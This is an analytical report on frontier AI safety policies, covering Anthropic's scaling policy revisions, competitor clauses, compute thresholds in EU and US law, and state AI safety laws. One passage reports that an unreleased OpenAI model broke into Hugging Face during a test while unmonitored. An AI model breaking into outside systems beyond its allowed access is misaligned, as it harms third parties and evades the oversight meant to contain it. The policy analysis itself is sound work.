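Anthropic's thresholds were far more ambiguous than the company had expected. In biology, quick tests could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous. Longer studies didn't settle it either, because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished. Anthropic added safeguards as a precaution, but being unable to rule out the danger was a weak argument for making everyone else do the same.

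Another reason was that Anthropic thought governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had little traction at the federal level in the United States. The company also doubted that it could meet the higher standards alone. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community.

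Anthropic's argument for no longer promising to pause depends on competition. If one developer pauses while others continue, the company argues, the least careful developers set the pace, the careful one loses its chance to do safety research and influence the rest, and the world could end up less safe. Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to persuade other people, but it isn't a reason to drop the promise, since Anthropic had already shown with Opus 4 that it could act on an uncertain result.

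Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful company adds a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and two careless rivals add 3% each, for a total of about 7%. If the careful company pauses, the total drops to about 6%. The pause makes the world less safe only if it raises the rivals' combined risk by more than one percentage point, perhaps because they no longer have a careful competitor to copy. The argument that a pause by Anthropic would make the world less safe therefore depends on how much safer Anthropic makes other companies, which nobody has measured.

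Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes the effect is strong. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He also concedes that this influence is greatest when Anthropic leads the field, and that leading speeds the field up. In the example above, that speedup would raise the rivals' 3% while the careful company is still in the race, which makes a pause look better.

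The old promise may also have discouraged honest assessments of models. If declaring a threshold crossed would force a company into very expensive security work or a pause, its staff have a reason to keep concluding that its model falls just short. GovAI lists this incentive among Anthropic's reasons for the change.

### The dispute over version 3

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, giving their own views in a GovAI analysis, reacted negatively at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and pause, keep the promise but use an escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last, because a commitment that a company won't follow misleads everyone who relies on it.

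Anthropic's first policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection. The promise to pause had therefore been conditional since at least 2024, although the condition was in a footnote. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that it was easy to get the impression that the company had committed itself irrevocably.

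That defence is accurate, but it also supports the critics. Many people read the promise as binding, and GovAI notes that Anthropic failed to correct them. The company's reputation benefited for more than two years from what looked like a firm commitment, and then the company cited the caveats. GovAI finds it understandable that some readers trust the new promises less.

Williams and Freund also worry about the new policy's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if competitors do so first or if it has a clear lead. They worry that other companies may copy the weaker commitments without the risk reports. They also argue that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. By November, Amodei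 was proposing federal rules on risk assessment, auditing and the pace of development, which partly addresses the complaint about regulation.

Others object to the strategy behind the policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic is drawing other companies into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, and that even its best safety practices are badly inadequate. On that view, setting an example does little good, because a rival that copied everything Anthropic does would still be dangerous. Days before the company's stock market debut in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

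GovAI's defence of the wording is convincing, because an open recommendation is better than a promise with a hidden escape clause. But Anthropic gave up a constraint in return for transparency, so whether the exchange was a good one depends on the risk reports. Their results so far are mixed. They gave METR something specific to criticise, but Anthropic wrote them and chose the redactions, and its policy hasn't yet required outside review of any of its models.

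### What competitors' behaviour allows

All three leading American developers have made some of their commitments depend on what other companies do, but in different ways:

| Policy | If competitors are less careful | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2 (2024–25) | It might lower its safeguards | It would also press the US government to act |
| Anthropic, version 3 (2026) | It need not follow its industry-wide recommendations | It must admit high absolute risk, and the board must approve a decision that relies heavily on marginal risk |
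| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to severe risk, and stay more protective than the rival |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework may depend on whether others adopt similar protocols | No set procedure |

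OpenAI's clause is the most carefully limited of these. It applies only after a rival has released a model, and the public would learn that OpenAI had used it. But it lets the least careful developer set the reference point. Suppose OpenAI's filters stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop 50%. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 60%, which is still more protective than the rival, if OpenAI also judged that the change added little to the overall risk. That judgement becomes easier to make as more unprotected models reach the market.

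Google DeepMind's condition is looser because it doesn't specify how many competitors have to adopt similar protocols or who decides whether they have. If every company made its safeguards depend on the others adopting them, each could truthfully say it hadn't acted because the others hadn't.

Anthropic's current policy also promises a "significant effort" to match a competitor's safeguard, though not necessarily a delay, if Anthropic has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and could match it at similar or lower cost. GovAI considers this commitment valuable and hopes other companies will copy it. But Anthropic expects that it often won't know enough about its competitors to tell whether its competitor clauses apply, so they may rarely force it to do anything.

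These clauses may not last long. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework, and OpenAI is replacing a text that mostly dates from December 2023, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover four areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process.

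The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice from all twelve documents would score only 52%, because much of what the criteria cover is missing from every framework. Nearly all the companies failed to set numerical limits on the risk they would accept, to specify the capability at which they would pause development, and to search systematically for risks nobody had yet identified.

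In the same month, METR reported a seemingly more favourable result, finding conditions for halting development in eight of twelve frameworks. The two results are compatible because METR recorded whether a framework contained such a condition, while the scoring also depends on how precise the condition is. A company that promises to stop "if risks become unacceptable" has a halting condition, but nobody can tell in advance when it would apply.

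The percentages measure how closely the documents match one view of good practice. They don't measure how safe the companies are, or show whether they behave well or keep their promises. Several of the researchers work at SaferAI, which has long argued for numerical risk limits, and a company that prefers capability thresholds for the reasons given earlier will lose points for it. The scores are already out of date for Anthropic, which published version 3 of its policy two months later. The new version would probably gain points for its risk reports and lose some for lacking a promise to pause.

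### Release decisions in 2026

Written thresholds affected some decisions in 2026, most clearly at OpenAI. In August, the company paused work on Astra when it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level for cyber capability. Constantin reports that OpenAI also held back its largest training run and paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. The company introduced monitoring that samples every token the model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. This monitoring requires roughly 20% extra computation.

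The threshold was one cause, and a break-in was another. During a test, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI hadn't been running the monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. The test result and the break-in came at about the same time, and outsiders can't tell which mattered more. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and set out the stronger safeguards it would need for release. This finding delayed Astra's release and changed its terms but didn't stop it.

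In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although no threshold required it to. It gave the model to selected organisations instead, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic had removed cyber operations from its policy less than two months earlier. The restriction was probably right, given the model's success in simulated attacks. But because no rule required it, none specified when it should end or what evidence would justify wider access.

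Anthropic's largest public delay was also voluntary. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had pushed back the training of its next model by at least six weeks, to improve its alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. The announcement came 20 days after Anthropic declared that it had met its research threshold, but its policy doesn't require a delay when that threshold is met.

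News reports differed on what Anthropic had paused. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described a delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported for CNN that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. The difference affects the risk because once a company has trained a model, it can use the model internally and thieves can steal it, even if the company hasn't released it.

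The delay seems to conflict with the reasoning behind version 3, which was that a company acting alone could make the world less safe by falling behind. Amodei wrote that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead is three months, the delay gives up half of it. The two positions are consistent if a company loses much less influence from a short delay than from a long pause, but the policy doesn't define how long a delay would be too long. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, so investors at least did not treat this delay as a disaster.

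Anthropic also said it would try a 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier model for research that improves the next one. Amodei would like the law to require about 60 to 90 days. A waiting period has an advantage over a capability threshold because nobody has to prove that a model has reached a particular ability, but someone still has to decide which models are advanced enough to require one. In early December, neither the delay nor the waiting period was part of the written policy, so Anthropic could drop both without amending it.

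### When the rule changes as the model approaches

Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to tell whether a company is correcting its policy or evading it. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted several lapses under its first policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, out of some tests. In one area, it hadn't designed the tests to provide the promised safety margin for a sixfold scale-up. Its new policy, published the same day, doubled the interval between tests to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

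The three-day delay hardly matters, but the missing margin is more serious because the margin allows a test to give warning before a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic said that nobody could yet predict abilities well enough to calculate such a margin. That was probably true, but the uncertainty was also a reason to use a larger margin. Instead, the company replaced the rule it hadn't followed with one that called for informal estimates.

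In May 2025, when Anthropic first applied its stricter protections, it also narrowed the security standard those protections had to meet. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the attackers the protections had to stop, and Anthropic extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. It argued that the main danger in biological misuse was that many people would get round the filters, and that few employees would be able to steal the model anyway. This argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing a year earlier, when Anthropic didn't have an immediate need to meet the standard.

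The clearest case is the threshold for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult. If the model had crossed it, the company would have had to publish a case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the company's policy removed both the threshold and the obligation. Anthropic had already voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covered some of the same issues, so it doesn't seem to have been avoiding the question. Still, the next model would have been even harder to clear, and Anthropic removed the obligation before any model triggered it.

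### Whether to keep a threshold that seems wrong

People who want companies to honour their thresholds even when they seem mistaken argue that a company usually discovers a threshold is wrong when a valuable model is about to cross it, which is when its judgement is least trustworthy. A company that keeps an overly strict rule loses some months and some revenue, but the harm from dropping a correct one may be impossible to undo. GovAI adds that an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led governments to act. A risk report that finds high risk and then justifies going ahead won't have the same effect.

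But old thresholds can be too strict or too lax. Anthropic's first policy would have required stricter safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. By 2024 the company thought that this ability, at the level it had originally specified, didn't need those safeguards, and it used the threshold to prompt further testing instead. Keeping the original rule would have diverted scarce security effort to a lesser risk. In biology, Anthropic's fivefold mark for planning trials was probably out of any model's reach. A company that stuck rigidly to it would have released Opus 4 with weaker protection.

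The claim that burdensome consequences discourage companies from judging honestly whether they have crossed a threshold has some support, since Anthropic declared its research threshold met only after making the consequences milder. OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence against the claim, because OpenAI declared its highest cyber threshold crossed even though its framework then required expensive safeguards. Two cases can't settle the question, and OpenAI would have found it hard to deny the danger after one of its models had broken into another company.

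Companies could get most of the benefit of both approaches by making their rules easier to tighten than to loosen. A company should be able to add safeguards or delay a model at any time, as Anthropic now can. When it wants to weaken a threshold, it could publish the change and its reasons several months ahead, and apply the new wording only to models it hasn't started testing. In the meantime, it could report whether its models meet the threshold under each wording. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report would then have had to state whether its models already gave "significant help" with novel weapons under the old threshold, and whether they could replace a scarce expert under the new one.

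## Compute thresholds in law and the assumptions behind them

Most laws on advanced AI use compute thresholds, which companies can't reword as they can their own. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the main thresholds as 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 in California and New York. Developers of models above these thresholds have extra duties, such as assessing and reporting severe risks. Both numbers date from 2023 and depend on assumptions about AI training that have since become much less accurate.

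### Why legislators count computation

Developers have to budget for computation in advance, so they know before training starts whether a law with a compute threshold will cover the finished model. Regulating dangerous abilities themselves would be more direct, but Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. By then someone may already have misused or stolen it.

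Training the largest models also requires huge data centres and chips that very few manufacturers can make. Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies, since no university or start-up could afford to reach the threshold. Outsiders could check some of this computing capacity. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the 2023 US executive order required reports from cloud companies that hosted well-connected clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

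Above all, more computation had reliably produced more capable models. Training GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation as training GPT-2. Belfield assumed that this trend would continue, and acknowledged that the proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly. The statutes include the compute threshold without stating that it depends on this assumption.

### How to count it

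For most language models, a simple approximation works well:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. For each training token, each parameter takes part in about six operations, two when the model reads the token (a multiplication and an addition) and four when training adjusts the parameter. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold and below the American one. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B is about this size, and the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

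The European Commission's guidelines (2025) describe two methods, one based on a model's architecture, which is used here, and one based on hardware. The second multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the training time. For example, 16,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 65 days, also perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

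In many newer models, only some of the parameters are active for any one token, and the formula counts only those. This can make a large difference:

| Model (invented) | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters active | 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| The same, with more data | 400 billion | 42 trillion | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
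| A tenth of parameters active | 40 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | No | No |

### Where the two numbers came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. No known training run had been that large, so the threshold would affect only the next generation of models. It was to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce defined better technical conditions. The order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

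President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the number was already in other rules. The AI Diffusion Framework, the Biden administration's export rules from that month, proposed requirements for models above 10^26, as *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) recounts. The Trump administration dropped those rules too. California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, SB 1047, added a second condition for coverage, that training cost more than $100 million. The governor vetoed it in 2024. When California passed SB 53 a year later, it kept the 10^26 threshold, which federal officials were supposed to replace, but not the separate threshold for biology.

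The EU set its threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU threshold was just below the compute used for the leading models of 2023. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares three thresholds. One at 10^26, which it places above the frontier, applies to models whose new abilities are hard to predict. One at 10^25, which it places at the frontier, may apply only once models already have dangerous abilities. One at 10^24 is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily.

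Neither the order nor the AI Act links its compute threshold to an estimate of harm. The Act presumes that a model above its threshold has "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the most advanced models improve, a model needs greater capabilities to meet that definition, but the threshold stays the same until someone changes it.

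### How well compute predicts ability

Developers often don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI has to estimate it, sometimes from benchmark scores. When its researchers tested this on models whose compute they knew, using the scores alone, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

An error of a factor of 2.2 is small compared with the 10,000-fold difference in compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4, so compute does broadly predict ability. But near a legal threshold, an error that size can change which side a model falls on. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold, but it scored like a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

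Compute would also match scores less closely across AI models in general. Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, because older models use less efficient algorithms and need more compute to reach the same score. It also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Compute is therefore a fairly good guide to ability among models of similar age and design, but a law has to apply to models of all ages and designs.

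### Cheaper training

Anthropic's research threshold uses an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train in late 2023 would take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP three years later, which is below both legal thresholds.

On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including models that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms.

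When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the 10^26 threshold a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish said the lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal more credible, though outsiders can't check the comparison while other developers keep their figures secret. He also said that relying on the American threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation.

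Others want to raise the European threshold instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to set it at 10^26 and review it periodically. The two proposals conflict less than they seem to, because a compute threshold can serve two purposes. A threshold meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise as training runs grow. The median scenario in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) has training compute growing 4.6-fold a year. If the threshold is meant to mark a fixed ability, such as giving useful advice on making a pathogen, it has to fall as models need less training compute to reach that ability.

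Starting from 10^26, after three years the threshold would be about 10^28 under the first policy and about 4 × 10^24 under the second, a difference of about 2,600 times. For misuse, the second purpose seems more important, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as dangerous when fifty other models can do the same. But a falling threshold would eventually cover developers with few resources and little ability to comply, which is why Belfield expected the threshold to rise.

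### Computation that the count leaves out

Pretraining used to account for nearly all of the computation behind a model's abilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives pretraining computation as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses when it answers have become more important.

Reinforcement learning is the easier of the two for a law to include, because the developer does it before release and can add its compute to the total. *backslashN's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) notes that McCandlish's figure for the Claude models already includes it. So Anthropic's models are below the American threshold even when reinforcement learning is counted.

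Computation used when a model responds is harder for a threshold to account for, because the user can increase it after release. Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10% of its tries and an attacker can test each one. Twenty independent tries raise the chance of at least one success to 88% without any change in the training computation.

A developer can also save computation through distillation, which means training a small model on a stronger model's outputs. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example generates a trillion tokens of training text. At two operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, including that text, takes another 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The total of 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP is about a third of the European threshold. If regulators also counted the computation used to train the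 larger model, the total would be almost 4 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold.

The recitals of the AI Act include the compute used to generate synthetic data, but the example shows that the total depends heavily on where the count starts. The total is even harder to work out if the teacher model belongs to another company that doesn't publish its compute figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists distillation, fine-tuning and splitting a training run across reporting boundaries as ways to get around a compute threshold. It adds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

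### The EU's one-third rule

Many companies adapt existing models instead of training their own, so the EU had to decide when an adapted model counts as a new one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this high threshold is meant to keep most companies that fine-tune or adapt models from being treated as providers.

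For the 400-billion-parameter model, a third of the original training compute is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, or training on another 5 trillion tokens. Few companies would ever do that much. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the guidelines set a different threshold if the original model has systemic risk and the modifier can't find out or estimate its training compute. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company modifying this model under those conditions would therefore become a provider after training on about 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 5 trillion.

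The rule doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that the developer's later work on a model, including fine-tuning, counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. Otherwise a developer could present each round of improvement as a small modification. When an outside company exceeds the one-third threshold, its duties cover only the modification.

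The rule limits paperwork well but measures danger poorly, because a modifier can make a model much more dangerous with very little computation. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the original training compute, and removing a model's refusal training can take far less. The guidelines call the one-third figure indicative, and the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, so the Commission has some room to act below a third. But a company that relies on the number alone could conclude that it has no duties after removing the safeguards that made the original model acceptable.

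### Which models each line covers

Public counts are out of date and uncertain, but they show how quickly the numbers may grow:

| Date | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, estimate | About 30 | 2 |
| Mid-2025, Epoch AI's list | 33, and 22 more that might be | 2 with a published estimate (Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4) |
| Start of 2027, Epoch AI's projection | – | About 30 (10 to 80 across scenarios) |
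| End of 2028, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* | 165 (90% interval 103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Epoch AI's projection covers only notable models and doesn't count variants of the same model separately, while a law may count each variant. The forecasts assume training runs keep growing roughly as they did before 2025. McCandlish's disclosure suggests the forecasts may be too high, at least for Anthropic.

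A model's training compute is easy for its developer to measure, but not for outsiders. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the European threshold applied to the 22 uncertain models, and even models on the main list may not belong there. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, but it labels the estimate speculative and thinks the true value was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

A compute threshold meant to identify the most capable models clearly misses some of them. In March 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 among the most capable models available. QwQ-32B has 32 billion parameters, so it would have needed 52 trillion training tokens to reach the European threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. R1 builds on DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters and was trained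 on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, not counting the later training that produced R1. Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini were probably below 10^25.

By contrast, Inflection-2, a 2023 chatbot model that newer and smaller models soon surpassed, is right at the European threshold, with a reported 1.0 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI suspects that the video generators Sora and Veo are above that threshold, though neither can guide anyone through laboratory work. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, is well above the American threshold at an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations, while most of the much more capable Claude models of 2026 are below it.

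### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these examples, but reply that a threshold only selects which models to examine, and that closer tests should decide which are dangerous. The California report, which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, gives the fullest version of this argument.

Bommasani and colleagues divide possible thresholds into four groups by what they measure, which can be the developer (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build the model (such as compute), the model's abilities, or its effect on society. They recommend choosing a threshold based on the law's purpose. Legislators can exempt small businesses if they want to protect start-ups, but should use tests of a dangerous ability if they want to prevent its misuse.

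The quantity that matches best may not be practical to use, so the report also considers when each quantity can be measured, how easily, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does very well on timing and reasonably well on ease of measurement, but verifying it may require access to the developer's computing facilities. The report warns that earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many decided they weren't.

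Bommasani and colleagues conclude that legislators should not base thresholds on compute alone, and that compute may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft report. Some thought compute thresholds were necessary and others wanted the report to reject them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them agreed they had significant flaws.

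A compute threshold used as a filter needs a second stage of review, and EU law provides one. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and can argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results, the size of its training data, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. These powers could correct most of the mistakes above, if the Commission uses them.

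California's law has no comparable way to cover a model below the 10^26 threshold. A company with one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer, so the law covers Anthropic even though most of its models fall below it. But duties that apply to a particular frontier model don't extend to the company's models below the threshold, however capable they are.

A first filter should also be set low. If it selects a harmless model, the developer does some extra work, but if it misses a dangerous one, that model may go unexamined. The forecasts for 2028 suggest that a lower threshold would be practical, since 10^25 would cover only about twice as many models as 10^26. The filter argument therefore supports the European threshold well but the American one only weakly.

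### Other triggers

Legislators could use several other triggers, alone or together with compute:

| Trigger | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's revenue or spending | Accountants can check it, and it spares small companies | Misses small companies with powerful models; may include large ones that only experiment with AI |
| Capability tests | Closest to the danger | Results come after training, and experts disagree about which tests to trust |
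| Number of users | Shows how many people a failure could affect | Known only after release, and hard to count for open-weight models |
| Distance from the best models | Adjusts as AI improves | Misses specialised models, and older models that remain dangerous |
| List of named companies or models | Simple and certain | Somebody has to keep it current and defend each choice |

California's SB 53 already combines two of these, reserving its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Bommasani and colleagues are wary of general measures of company size, and give DeepSeek as an example of a small developer with an influential model. Revenue is less of a problem as a second condition, when it only determines how much a covered company must do, though a company exempt from the heavier duties could still cause serious harm.

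Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier AI if its performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. This definition still works if training comes to need less compute, because it ignores how the developer achieved the result. But if progress slowed, very few systems might be in scope, and the definition would exclude a model trained on biological data that had a dangerous specialty but poor general scores. Brundage and colleagues suggest adding separate triggers for particular risks.

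Capability tests have the problems described in earlier sections, and legal consequences would give developers another reason to prefer low scores. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which is measured earlier and shows how well a model predicts text. This loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as more computation. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so it leaves out a growing share of what makes models capable.

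A list would be feasible while only a few companies can train the most advanced models. The Commission's power to designate individual models is already close to such a list. A list is slower to cover new models, because a regulator has to notice each one and justify adding it, whereas a numerical threshold applies automatically. The best arrangement is probably a low compute threshold with a power to add models that tests show to be dangerous, which is roughly what the EU has on paper.

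### Who can move the lines

The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which doesn't require a new law, but the AI Act gives no formula for doing so. Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of the Act's deadlines in 2026, but Rijo still gave the threshold as 10^25 that October. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), so companies now face penalties based on a threshold set for the models of 2023.

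*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to update compute thresholds. Regulators would give every new model a broad set of ability tests and lower the threshold when a model reached a given level with less computation than earlier models had needed. For example, if models once needed 10^26 FLOP to reach that level and a new one needs only 4 × 10^25, the new threshold would be 4 × 10^25, or lower still to leave a margin for imprecise tests. The tests would only have to show how much less computation models need for the same general ability, not identify every dangerous ability. But regulators would need accurate compute figures from developers, most of whom still treat them as trade secrets.

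Only California's legislature can change the compute threshold in SB 53. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027. McCandlish published Anthropic's figures four weeks before that date.

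## How company frameworks and government tests enter the law

Compute thresholds determine only which developers and models a law covers. Legislators in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have mostly let developers decide which abilities are dangerous and what they must do about them, and have made them answerable for following the rules the developers wrote. In June 2026, the US federal government instead began to build its own test, which is classified.

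### Three state laws

California passed SB 53 in September 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have a model above the compute threshold and more than $500 million in annual revenue. The text, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires them to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the developer's capability thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights and the risks from models it uses internally.

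The law sets no capability threshold. It refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so a developer that set one far too high would still comply if it published the threshold and kept to it. The bill is a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

When a developer releases a model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. An ordinary system card is enough. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations.

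New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, reports that she had agreed on changes with the legislature and that in March 2026 she signed amendments bringing the act close to California's law. Another law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), stresses that some provisions still differ markedly. One of these lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write rules. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), allows that office to demand further reports from developers, so New York can require more reporting without passing another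 law.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, it was the first state to require a yearly independent audit. The main differences between the three laws are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each subject | "In detail", how it "handles" each subject | How it "approaches" each subject |
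| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

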